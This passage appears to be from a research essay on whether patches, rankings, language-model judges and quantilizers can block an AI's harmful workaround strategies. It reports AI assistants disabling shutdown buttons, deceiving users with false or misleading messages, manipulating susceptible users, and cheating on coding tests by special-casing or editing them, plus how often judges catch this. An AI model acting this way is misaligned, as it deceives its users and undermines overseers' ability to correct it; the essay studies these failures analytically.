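which is about 19 here. A designer using plain empowerment might have added a penalty for long menus, and would have had to guess how long is too long.

The same reasoning leads the assistant to check orders. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces capability by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, the person's capability to get what they want is 0.89. If it asks for the order twice before acting, and starts again if the answers differ, capability rises to 0.96. Asking a third time loses more through delay than it gains in accuracy. The assistant would also make binding commitments about its own future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond.

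The results about switching the assistant off are less reassuring. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the assistant adds d bits to a person's power while it is running. It can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. A working button gives the person one more choice, worth 1 bit, but pressing pause removes the assistant's help temporarily, and pressing destroy removes it permanently. Under most settings, the assistant does best to leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button.

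It disables the pause button too if it expects people to press it often. In a numerical example where help raises a person's power from 90 to 100, Heitzig and Potham find that the pause button survives only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. This seems too optimistic. Their proof raises the amount of power to a fixed exponent, while their own definitions put the amount of power in the exponent. Following the definitions, with both inequality parameters set to 1 and almost no discounting, the condition becomes

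chance of a pause × (2^d − 1) < 1

The assistant tolerates pauses on up to a third of steps when d = 2, but on only about one step in 1,000 when d = 10. Each further bit of help roughly halves the limit, so the assistants people find most useful would be the hardest to pause. This matters for patching because a designer who discovers a fault in the measure will want to press one of these buttons.

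### Are the suggested extra terms patches?

Heitzig and Potham name several other incentives that might be undesirable. An assistant doing research for people could become more powerful than they are because only the assistant understands some of the findings. It might also give people false beliefs about each other. Suppose two fishing crews share a lake, and each would overfish if it expected the other to. An assistant can save the fish by falsely telling each crew that the other has promised to hold back. Both crews can then attain more of their possible goals, so the measure rewards the assistant for lying.

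To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty that grows with the gap between how people expect each other to behave and how the assistant expects them to behave. The penalty targets a foreseen behaviour but leaves the reason for the lie in place. The assistant could instead invent an inspector who patrols the lake. Each crew would then correctly expect the other to hold back, so the penalty would be zero even though the assistant had deceived everyone. This is a nearest unblocked strategy in Yudkowsky's sense, and the assistant wouldn't need to be especially capable to use it.

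People may come to depend on the assistant too much, so Heitzig and Potham also propose making it assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even start minimizing human power. This assumption lowers the value of every plan that would leave people helpless if the assistant failed, including plans nobody has thought of, so it is closer to a correction of the measure than to a patch against one behaviour. It would probably also give the assistant a reason to keep the destroy button working. But if the assumed chance is too small, a plan that makes people dependent can still score highest.

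The list of possible goals can also distort the measure, because someone has to decide how finely to divide them. For the couple deciding whether to have a child, the list might contain 1,000 holiday destinations and a single goal of having a child. If parenthood puts half the destinations out of reach, preventing it barely lowers the measure, while allowing it lowers the measure by about one bit. Heitzig and Potham consider treating every state of the world as a separate goal, so that nobody has to write the list. The result would then depend on how much detail the assistant's world model includes.

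Stated requirements have an advantage over penalties because each one applies to every situation at once. But they constrain the form of the measure, and no one has shown that whatever scores highest on it is acceptable. A missing requirement can leave a gap just as a missing penalty can. Heitzig and Potham write that the metrics will almost certainly miss some subtle aspects of power, which is one reason their assistant maximizes the score only softly. They say the most important next step is thorough, independent red-teaming of the whole approach, in which people deliberately search for failures. One such failure is wishful thinking, where the assistant's model of the world or its list of goals is wrong in ways that make its plans look good.

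### Ranking the goals

A general rule against saying false things would cover both the fake promise and the fake inspector. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant such a rule and ranks it above the assistant's task. The full objective has five parts, in order of priority:

1. Deference: wait for a human's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: keep the off-switch working.
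3. Truthfulness: say nothing false.
4. Low impact: a version of attainable utility preservation that uses the assistant's beliefs about the world.
5. Task reward, which has a fixed upper and lower limit.

Nayebi studies these five parts in an off-switch game. The assistant has a proposed action and can send the human a message. It then acts immediately (which disables the switch), waits for the human to say yes or no, or shuts itself down. Its score is a weighted sum of the five parts, with weights far enough apart that lower-ranked parts can never outweigh a higher-ranked one.

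Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the task reward runs from −1 to 1 and every nonzero impact measurement is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At worst, an assistant that waits also lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task, for a score of 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. That is still better than acting without approval and doing everything else perfectly, which scores −10 + 6 + 1 = −3.

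Limiting the task reward solves a problem with ordinary penalties, because it also limits what the assistant can gain from any violation. In the first corridor example, a weight of 1.2 bits failed because the designer had underestimated how much the assistant could gain by removing the colleague. Human empowerment could take the last place on Nayebi's list, but only if the designer capped it, since a person's power in bits keeps rising as the assistant finds more options.

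Nayebi's ranking also avoids Salge and Polani's objection that a tiny improvement in the top goal is nearly always available, because the assistant can reach the best value of each higher goal. Once it has waited for approval and told the truth, it can gain nothing more from those goals and can turn to the next one.

### What the proof guarantees

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch working, sends only true messages and has the least possible impact, and then does the task as well as those conditions allow. This guarantees obedience but not good results, because if the human approves everything, the assistant can meet every single-round criterion for corrigibility and still do harm.

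Real systems have to learn their objectives, so Nayebi also allows for errors. One is the largest gap between the learned score and the true one, and the other is how far the assistant's plan falls short of the best plan. The chance of a violation is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

where C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. For the weights above, C is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of a violation is at most 16%.

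The crucial assumption is about the scoring error. Nayebi's abstract describes it as a mean-squared error, which is a kind of average, but the theorems use the maximum error over everything that could happen in the game. A learned measure of truthfulness could be accurate on average and badly wrong about a few unusual messages. A strong optimizer is likely to find those messages because the learned score for them is too high. So the proof assumes away much of the problem that the nearest unblocked strategy argument describes. Nayebi acknowledges this fairly openly and says the remaining problem is to learn the measures accurately.

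The guarantee also weakens quickly over several rounds. The proof requires each safety margin to exceed anything the assistant could gain or lose later. Combined with the order of the weights, this means the assistant must value each round at less than a tenth of the one before. The bound on the chance of a violation grows more than elevenfold with each round, so it is over two billion times larger after ten rounds than after one. Nayebi notes that increasing the top weight cannot fix this for a patient assistant, and suggests limiting the rewards further.

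Nayebi shows that no program can determine for every possible agent and environment whether the agent will misbehave, so checking finished assistants directly cannot always replace such proofs. Given any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if that program ever stops and otherwise does nothing. A perfect checker could then tell whether any program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Nayebi's result matters most for an agent that an attacker has altered, because its designers no longer know what is inside it. Someone could still prove that one particular agent is safe. Nayebi argues that checking a limited number of steps is feasible, though random trials cannot distinguish a violation that never happens from one that is extremely rare.

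### What a ranking fails to register

Nayebi's ranking prevents the assistant from trading safety for reward, but it does nothing about a harmful strategy that doesn't lower the score on the higher goals. For example, Nayebi points out in the proof that a true message can leave out crucial information. Once the assistant has met the higher goals, it predicts how the human will reply to each permitted true message and sends the one that best serves the task.

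Suppose the assistant wants the colleague out of the corridor. It tells the user that someone blocked the way on half of last week's trips and that there is a free desk on the third floor. It leaves out that the colleague moved down from the third floor because he has trouble with stairs. It then waits for the user to decide, and the user approves the transfer. The assistant has deferred to the user, left its switch alone and said nothing false. Giving truthfulness a weight of a million would not change this, since the message already gets the highest possible score for it.

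The February 2026 revision of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* answers that the low-impact goal stops true but misleading statements when they lead to something irreversible. That may work for demolishing a building. But the colleague's transfer is easy to reverse, at least on paper, and the measure, like attainable utility preservation, registers it only if one of its auxiliary goals depends on the colleague's position.

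Making the impact measure more sensitive can make the assistant less useful, because the measure ranks above usefulness. With the weights above, any impact that registers lowers the score by at least 2.5 points, while the task can change it by at most 2. Nayebi's model also counts the impact of approved actions. If unlocking doors registers as an impact, the assistant therefore scores highest by finding a true message that persuades the user to leave them locked. This is a serious problem for a human-empowerment objective, because its purpose is to change what people can do.

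The revised version also repairs the impact measure, which originally compared the world before and after an action. It now uses the stepwise inaction baseline that Turner and colleagues had introduced years earlier. Nayebi also added an auxiliary goal that penalizes the assistant for altering its own values or getting a human to alter them. The new baseline improves the measure in general, but the added goal targets one foreseen behaviour and so has the form of a patch. Giving such a patch priority prevents lower-ranked goals from outweighing it, but doesn't make its description of unwanted behaviour any more complete.

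How complete the descriptions can be depends on what engineers measure. In the 2025 version, Nayebi suggests scoring a language model's truthfulness by its factual accuracy, with the help of retrieved documents. The message about the third floor would pass that test. In the 2026 version, Nayebi drops the claim that the framework is ready for implementation and says it is not a turn-key solution for current language models.

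## Whether the forbidden strategies can be listed or learned

Nayebi ranks a restriction above the assistant's task, which helps only if someone has described the restricted behaviour well enough. The variety premise of the nearest unblocked strategy argument is that nobody can do this, because the harmful options are too many and too varied. Some evidence comes from cases where people wrote a rule, someone else looked for ways around it, and the rule-writers tried again.

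### A wargame with too many ships to check

In 1981, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a tournament for a wargame in which players design fleets of futuristic ships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules ran to over a hundred pages of costs and trade-offs. He designed his fleet with Eurisko, a program that explored a subject by following rules of thumb and could invent new ones. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives an example of such a rule: if something takes two inputs of the same kind, see what happens when both inputs are the same. Applied to multiplication, this rule leads to squaring.

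In the wargame, Eurisko's rule of thumb led to a loophole. Every fleet had to keep a certain share of its tonnage away from the fighting, in ships that carried fuel for the others. The rule of thumb suggested using warships as the fuel ships, so that a ship damaged at the front could trade places with a fresh warship from the rear. The game explicitly allowed this exchange, but players had only used it in desperation, near the end of a close battle.

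The organizers changed the rules for 1982 so that trading places was no longer instantaneous. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one new loophole, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't reduce the agility of the whole fleet. This looks like a nearest unblocked strategy, since trading places and self-sinking both stop damaged ships from weakening the rest.

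Other rule changes worked better. In the companion paper *EURISKO*, Lenat describes a tiny boat in the 1981 fleet that ordinary warships could not hit. If the fleet was losing, he could leave only this boat at the front, repair everything else behind it, and in effect start the battle again. The organizers banned repairs, which made the boat almost worthless, and he mentions no substitute for it. His main ships also changed, from slow and heavily armored in 1981 to fast and unarmored in 1982.

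Eurisko's fleet won again anyway. The program had kept its general lessons from the previous year, such as choosing designs that are nearly extreme. A patch can therefore permanently remove one strategy and still leave the optimizer in a good position to find another.

The organizers had little hope of checking every design. A ship had about 50 features with roughly 10 possible values each, which makes about 10^50 designs for a single ship, and a fleet could combine up to 100 designs. The game's designers had built a mathematical model in which the best fleet had about 20 giant ships, whereas Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships. Some gaps in the rules were also very small. Each hit to a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

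The rules defined winning exactly, but they needed patching because the organizers also wanted fleets that made some sense as fleets, and the rules only partly expressed that. A designer who can calculate someone's empowerment exactly but cares about more than that number is in a similar position.

Two tournaments are little evidence, and Eurisko did not search alone. Lenat reviewed its results about every 12 hours, threw out ideas he thought were bad, and gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win. Still, the case shows that a search far weaker than today's AI systems could find gaps in a written rulebook that its writers had missed.

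### Banning drugs by name, by family and by effect

In Yudkowsky's happiness story, the programmers penalize every drug on a list and the AI plans to invent one that isn't on it. Human chemists already do this. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) received reports of 50 new psychoactive substances in 2025, about one a week (*European Drug Report 2026*). That brought the number it monitors to 1,050 (EUDA 2026, summary of the report).

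Governments have responded by banning whole chemical families. China did this in 2021 for synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made drugs that act like cannabis, and supplies to Europe fell. EUDA says legal controls in Europe and source countries have helped reduce the number of new substances appearing each year, particularly in the families they target. This is evidence that broader patches work better than narrow ones.

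But each ban left out other chemical families. A different group of cannabinoids, made by chemically altering compounds from the cannabis plant, reached Europe in 2022, and laboratories had identified 40 of them by the end of 2025. Sellers marketed them as legal alternatives to cannabis. In July 2025, China banned all nitazenes, a family of very strong opioids. Reports of another family, the orphines, then increased, and EUDA thinks the ban is probably why. Some production of the banned cannabinoids also appears to have moved to Europe. Seizures and recorded imports of new substances together reached 55 tonnes, the fifth record in a row, so counting new substances alone would overstate the bans' success.

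Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, is broader still. It bans the supply of any substance that can have a psychoactive effect, unless the substance is exempt. One stated aim was to end a game of "cat and mouse" with makers of slightly altered drugs. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that 332 retailers had stopped selling new psychoactive substances. It also found that use among adults had dropped considerably, mostly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 were taking them. The ban covered the whole country at once, so the review had no comparison group and could not prove that the ban caused these changes.

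The definition held up in court, where defendants argued unsuccessfully that laughing gas was not psychoactive or that the exemption for medicines covered it. However, street dealers took over much of the trade, and use in prisons continued or increased. New substances also kept appearing. The Home Office suggested that chemists still had a reason to evade an older British law with heavier penalties, or the laws of other countries.

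Most of these failures are different from the ones Yudkowsky describes. The street dealers broke the law instead of exploiting a gap in its definition. An AI that gave enough weight to a penalty would not break the rule in this way. The British case therefore suggests that people can sometimes close the gaps in a list by describing an effect instead of the many ways to produce it.

Banning by effect is harder to copy for human empowerment. Parliament was willing to ban every psychoactive product outside a short list of exemptions. A designer can't ban the effect that an empowerment assistant is scored on, because increasing the user's influence is the assistant's purpose. The designer has to ban harm to other people instead, and "harm" is much harder to test for than "psychoactive". Judges could also decide what the wording of the British law covered, whereas a penalty in a formula applies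 exactly as written.

### Yudkowsky's alternative: a list of approved strategies

Yudkowsky offers an explanation for why such descriptions seem easier to write than they are. "Do this, but not in any weird, worthless way" sounds like a short instruction, just as "poisonous" sounds like a simple property, but both hide a great deal of detail. In the Arbital article, he argues that the instruction is short only for someone who already shares the speaker's values. People who overlook this may feel that an AI that keeps finding weird, worthless ways is being perverse, and that a few examples should have been enough. Yudkowsky expects that examples chosen by people would leave much of the concept unspecified.

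He therefore recommends limiting the AI to strategies that people have actively approved, in conservatively drawn categories, instead of listing forbidden ones. If a designer then leaves something off the list, the assistant becomes less useful rather than harmful.

An approved list excludes the new strategies that become available as the option space grows, including useful ones, and this can greatly reduce the user's empowerment. Suppose the assistant could unlock doors for 3.0 bits of empowerment or open a second corridor for 5.3. If its designer approves unlocking doors and never thinks of the corridor, the user loses 2.3 bits. This loss tends to grow with the assistant's ability, because much of the value of a very capable assistant lies in ideas that its designer would not have had.

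Such a list also doesn't always prevent harm, because a designer usually approves individual actions rather than whole plans. With 10 approved actions and plans of 10 steps, there are 10 billion possible plans. Eurisko's fuel-ship trick used only moves that the rules allowed. An office assistant with permission to send email could still get the colleague transferred. The designer could approve particular messages instead, but the assistant could then send little more than form letters.

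Lists of approved actions are a good choice when the useful actions are few and well understood, or when a mistake would be very harmful. A hospital might reasonably restrict a medicine-delivery robot to ten fixed routes, for example. Such lists are a poor match for human empowerment, whose appeal was that nobody has to say in advance what help a person will need.

### Armstrong's alternative: learning the rule behind the patches

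Stuart Armstrong suggested treating patches as examples to learn from. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase while rushing through its work. Its designer forbids it to break white vases, and it then breaks a blue one. More patches follow for red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with enamel. A person would have understood after the first accident, so Armstrong proposed having the robot infer what general behaviour the patches were meant to prevent. It might then conclude that it should not break any vases.

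Even a single patch requires some learning, because "Don't break white vases" has to apply in any room, at any time and in any light. Armstrong hoped that this ability to generalize could be extended much further, so that a system given enough varied patches would also infer restrictions nobody had mentioned, such as not imprisoning small children.

The vase is a favorable example because the rule people want is also the simplest one that fits. A rule against breaking vases is simpler than one against breaking white vases, so a learner that prefers simple explanations will tend to learn the rule people want. When that rule is more complicated than an alternative that also fits, the learner will tend to favor the alternative.

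Armstrong himself raised one alternative that is always available. Every patch comes from a person, so "avoid anything that makes this person object" fits the examples as well as "avoid breaking things" does. More patches of the same kind will not distinguish the two rules, because they differ only when the robot can break a vase without the person finding out, or can talk the person into accepting the breakage. A system that had learned to avoid objections would then have a reason to conceal and persuade. To teach it to avoid breakage instead, the designer would need examples of successful deception that somebody discovered later, which would leave out any deception that nobody discovered.

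Eurisko produced a primitive version of this failure. It scored each rule of thumb on how useful it had been, and one rule rose almost to the maximum of 1,000 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. Lenat was excited by the score until he worked out how the rule had got it. He found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add.

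### Language models as judges of what people meant

Armstrong and Yudkowsky wrote before any machine could discuss such rules in ordinary language. A modern language model can, and it doesn't need to learn them from a series of broken vases. If asked whether locking a colleague in a cupboard is an acceptable way to clear a corridor, it will answer no, and it will usually give the same answer about the rumor of layoffs and the fire drills.

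This considerably weakens Yudkowsky's case. He doubted that a modest set of examples could convey a complicated concept, but a language model has already learned much of the concept from an enormous amount of human writing. The examples or instructions only have to indicate which concept someone means, which takes far less information than teaching it from scratch. Similarly, the word "poisonous" is useful to anyone who already knows about poisons.

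A designer could use this ability by having a language model read each of the assistant's plans and penalize the harmful ones. The list of penalties would then have a single entry, something like "anything of low value", which Yudkowsky said would be enough if the AI understood it exactly as people do. The question is then whether the language model would still catch harmful plans when another system is searching for plans that it will approve.

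In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model reported it. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

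The researchers then had a second language model read the training conversations and remove those in which the chat model behaved harmfully. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chat model learned instead to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Both behaviours let it avoid admitting the error. This is close to a textbook nearest unblocked strategy, even though the second model had been told to look for harm in general, not just for one kind of lie.

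Filtering often helped in the other settings, but none of the four versions the researchers tried was clearly best. In settings where the model learned to encourage users' harmful impulses or agree with extreme political opinions, the judge removed most of the bad conversations. The model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the judge had considered harmless. Armstrong hoped a system would extend a prohibition beyond its examples, but this model generalized from the borderline behavior the judge allowed to harmful behavior.

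Mixing in ordinary safety training helped little, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was under control.

Another result supports the worry that a model may manipulate the people who supply its examples. In a setting modelled on therapy, the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users easy to win over with harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

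The experiment used small models and simulated users, and its judge was also small by the standards of 2026. A better judge would presumably have noticed the remarks about the weather, but a better optimizer would presumably have found something harder to spot. The experiment doesn't show whether judges or optimizers improve faster.

### Understanding a restriction and being moved by it

A judge can fail because it does not recognize a harm, but a system can also recognize that people would object and go ahead anyway. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides some evidence on this. It alters the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 when the instructions imply 2. No honest solution can pass, so every pass shows that the model cheated.

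The prompt's wording strongly affected how often the models cheated. On one set of fairly simple tasks, GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated in 92% of cases when told to follow the instructions, pass all the tests and not modify the tests. Under the strictest prompt, models were to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to shape their code just to pass. This prompt lowered GPT-5's rate to 1%, but the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell only to 33%.

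GPT-5 could evidently recognize the faulty tests, since it handled them properly when told to. Cheating under the loosest prompt is only weak evidence of misbehaviour, because that prompt asks the model to pass all the tests, which gives it some excuse. That excuse mostly disappears on a harder set of tasks involving several files of real software, where the strict wording reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%.

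Three of the four cheating methods that Zhong and colleagues identified complied with the ban on modifying the tests but broke the broader instruction not to shape code just to pass. Some models wrote programs that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. Others wrote programs that counted how often the test had called them and changed their answers accordingly, or that created objects that compared as equal to anything. Locking the test files largely stopped models that had been editing them but did not stop the other methods. Hiding the files brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks, which is the same kind of drawback that an approved list has.

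The most effective remedy on the harder tasks was telling the models to request human help, which would end the attempt, if they found an error in the task. This gave them an acceptable alternative to cheating. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The drop suggests that GPT-5 had been able to spot the error in most of the cases where it cheated. It is also an example of a restriction working better once the harmless option improves.

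Zhong and colleagues also measured how well language models could catch the cheating, and the models caught 86% to 89% of it on the simpler tasks but only 42% to 65% on the harder ones. These figures give a rough idea of the coverage rate a designer might get from a language-model judge. If an assistant had four harmful options that outscored its best harmless one, and the judge caught each independently with a probability of 0.89, it would catch all four about 63% of the time. With a probability of 0.65, that falls to 18%. Current models may do better, but the cheating models in this test had not been trained to get past the judge, and such training would make their cheating harder to catch.

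Training can also change what a system does with its understanding. Williams and colleagues let their chat models write out private reasoning before answering. Models trained on user ratings almost never used this reasoning to decide against giving harmful advice. They usually wrote that the advice was good for the user, even in cases designed to make this hard to argue. This reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about motives. But it does show that a trained model can keep using moral language and still give harmful advice.

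If an assistant is a strong optimizer, understanding what its user would object to could even make matters worse. The assistant can use that knowledge to respect the objections or to choose a plan the user won't notice. Which it does depends on its goals, and so partly on how far training makes models pursue reward. An assistant that maximizes empowerment minus a judge's penalties has a reason to avoid harm only when the judge would penalize it.

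The alternative is to make the restriction part of what the system aims at. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, attempts this. It replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Explanations can apply to situations that no list mentions, which is the generalization Armstrong wanted. Firm rules cover less, but they are harder to reinterpret with a clever argument. Williams and colleagues gave a similar kind of document to one of their judges, which did not clearly outperform the others. But that judge only chose which conversations the chat model learned from, so the model still learned from users' ratings and never from the reasons in the document.

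## Mild optimization as a reply

A designer who doubts that any list, learned rule or judge will catch every harmful option can instead try to make the system search less hard for high scores. An assistant that doesn't look for the highest score may never find the gap in its penalties. Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates the aim with an AI told to paint one car pink, which should paint the car and stop, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. Premise 1 of the nearest unblocked strategy argument, that the system searches for whatever raises the score, would be mostly false of such an assistant. Proposals for building one differ greatly in how much protection they give.

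### Settling for enough

The simplest rule is satisficing, which means accepting any option that reaches a threshold. In the five-option example, the four harmful options score between 5.2 and 6.0 bits, and the harmless one, unlocking doors, scores 3.0. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 bits can choose any of the five, but one with a threshold of 4 bits can choose only a harmful option. So a low threshold permits the harmless option without favoring it, and the result depends on which acceptable option the assistant considers first.

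Capping the score doesn't make an assistant mild, because the assistant still maximizes its chance of reaching the cap. Suppose the AI in Arbital's example gets 1 point if at least one car is pink, and nothing for further cars. It still prefers a 99.99% chance of a pink car to a 99.9% chance, and painting more cars always raises the chance a little. Likewise, an assistant that earns nothing beyond 3 bits of user empowerment still has a reason to lock up anyone who might someday stand in the corridor.

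SatisfIA, a research project on AI that doesn't maximize, replaces the threshold with a chosen target. Its agents try to make the expected score equal that target, so overshooting also counts as a failure. An agent with a correct model of the world can provably do this whenever the target lies between the lowest and highest expected scores it can achieve.

An agent that hits its target only on average can still do harm. If doing nothing scores 1 bit, an assistant with a target of 3 bits could freeze the bystander 40% of the time and do nothing the rest of the time. The researchers give a more extreme example, an agent that restores the preindustrial average temperature by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their own algorithm mixes less extreme actions. They also point out that many plans usually hit a target while very few reach a maximum, so an agent can choose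 among them by general safety criteria such as low impact. Those criteria would have to detect the harm, so the known faults of impact measures would matter here as well.

### Taylor's quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a rule for choosing actions that comes with a guarantee. It starts from a trusted distribution, which gives the probability that a reasonably safe source, such as a human assistant, would take each action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best-scoring 1% of what the human would do.

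Keeping only 1% of the distribution makes each surviving action at most 100 times as likely as before. In general:

chance that the quantilizer takes an action ≤ chance that the human takes it ÷ q

Now suppose each action does some amount of harm that the score leaves out, and that this amount is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the harm and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's bound:

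expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the human ÷ q

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes her results, gives the limit as 10 times the human's expected harm for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. It adds that quantilizing is the best strategy that limits harm in this way.

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. Suppose a human assistant would use some exploit in 1 of every 10,000 decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 uses it at most 1% of the time, however high it scores and even if nobody has thought of it. A maximizer would use it every time it scored highest. This answers the variety premise better than any list of penalties can.

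A designer can get much the same protection by drawing 100 suggestions from a model of the human and choosing the one with the highest score. An option can be chosen only if it is among the 100, and the chance of that is at most 100 times its probability in a single draw.

### Many small decisions

A 1% limit is less reassuring for an assistant that makes many decisions. Over 100 independent decisions at that rate, the chance of using the exploit at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, compared with about 1% for the human over the same 100 decisions.

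The risk can grow much faster when a harm takes several steps. Suppose an assistant could get the colleague transferred with five slightly unusual emails, each of which a human would send 1% of the time. If those chances are independent, a human would send all five about once in 10 billion tries. An assistant that quantilizes each email separately, with q = 0.01, could send all five with certainty, because each falls within the top 1%. An assistant that quantilizes once, over the whole plan, would send all five at most once in 100 million tries.

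Quantilizing over whole plans is therefore far safer here, but the number of plans grows exponentially, and SatisfIA's researchers note that comparing a large share of them soon becomes impractical. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an algorithm that avoids this problem in a standard model of step-by-step decisions with a finite number of states. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty added to the reward. This generalizes the assumption that the harms in repeated decisions are independent. Five emails that are harmful only together are a difficult case for that assumption.

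The bound also requires that any effects the score leaves out be harmful, not beneficial. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that if these effects can include unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, only exact imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might drop the rare human actions that do enormous good. If the omitted harms are limited but the omitted benefits are not, either full maximization or pure imitation gives the best guarantee.

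Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In a pinball game, for instance, a maximizer could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than maximizers on the true goal in all three tasks. But they clearly beat imitation in only one, a hopping robot with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory's guarantees applied only to the pinball game. The tests support quantilizing as a protection against exploits, but are much weaker evidence that it makes an assistant more useful than the people it copies.

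### Soft choice without a trusted distribution

Heitzig and Potham's assistant, which maximizes their measure of human power, uses a different kind of mildness. It can take any action, but takes higher-scoring ones more often:

chance of an action ∝ 2^(β × score)

This is called soft, or Boltzmann, choice. The parameter β sets how strongly the assistant favors high scores. At β = 0 it ignores the scores, and as β grows its behavior approaches a maximizer's. With β = 1, each extra bit of score doubles an option's probability relative to the others.

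In the five-option example, a penalty of 10 bits for freezing the bystander leaves these chances when β = 1:

| Option | Score after the penalty | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the bystander | −4.0 bits | 0.04% |
| Block the bystander with boxes | 5.8 bits | 38% |
| Talk the bystander into leaving | 5.5 bits | 31% |
| Reserve every route | 5.2 bits | 25% |
| Unlock doors | 3.0 bits | 5% |

Before the penalty, the assistant unlocked doors about 4% of the time. The penalty nearly eliminated freezing, but most of that probability shifted to the other harmful options because they also score well. Making the assistant softer by lowering β doesn't help much either. At β = 0, it unlocks doors 20% of the time, the highest rate possible under this rule, but it also freezes the bystander 20% of the time.

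Soft choice counts options without accounting for how strange they are. If there were 1,000 ways to talk the bystander into leaving, all with about the same score, together they would leave almost no chance of choosing to unlock doors. A quantilizer that starts with every option equally likely has the same weakness. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes such quantilizers in its analysis of power-seeking.

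Suppose we add a trusted distribution based on a human assistant who would do each of the four harmful things once in 1,000 decisions and otherwise unlock doors. Multiplying these probabilities by the weights from after the first penalty raises the chance of unlocking doors from 5% to 98%.

Heitzig and Potham use soft maximization, without a trusted distribution, to guard against gaps in their measure and mistakes in the assistant's model of the world. It limits the effect of small errors. At β = 1, overrating an option by half a bit makes it only about 1.4 times as likely relative to the others, whereas a maximizer might switch to it entirely. An error of 10 bits makes it 1,024 times as likely. Soft maximization is therefore a reasonable precaution against a slightly wrong score, but it does little about a large exploit or a large family of harmful options.

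### Can mildness preserve itself?

A common objection to satisficing is that building a maximizer is a good way to reach a threshold. An AI content with a 95% chance of a pink car would also accept a plan to build a second AI that maximizes that chance, and the second AI would then look for an unblocked strategy. In Arbital's terms, satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer approves of its own way of choosing but also of others.

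Quantilization is a partial reply, because if a human would almost never hand the decision to a maximizer, Taylor's bound keeps this rare for the quantilizer too. The reply weakens as people get used to delegating decisions to powerful optimizers, since delegation would then make up a larger share of the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also expresses doubt that quantilizers would choose to build other quantilizers as their successors, so even if a quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximizer, the successor it does build may still be unsafe.

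### How safe and how capable is the source?

The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten one, which is probably safe even though nobody has inspected each apple. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) bounds the losses of an agent that chooses at random among high-reward states, when few states give false rewards. It suggests that policies for tampering with rewards may also be rare, since overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions.

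Some harms are common in human behaviour. Freezing a colleague in place would be bizarre, but plenty of office assistants reserve too many meeting rooms for their managers. If a human did this in 5% of cases and it scored well, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do it every time. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of ordinary selfishness by the same factor as that of strange exploits, and ordinary selfishness is much more common to begin with.

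The source can also be too weak. Like a list of approved strategies, a quantilizer leaves out anything the human would never do. If a brilliant idea occurs to people once in a million tries, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to choose it reliably. At that setting, the bound allows any harmful action to be up to a million times as likely as it is in the source. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, but also increases the risk until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

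### Staying close to a base model

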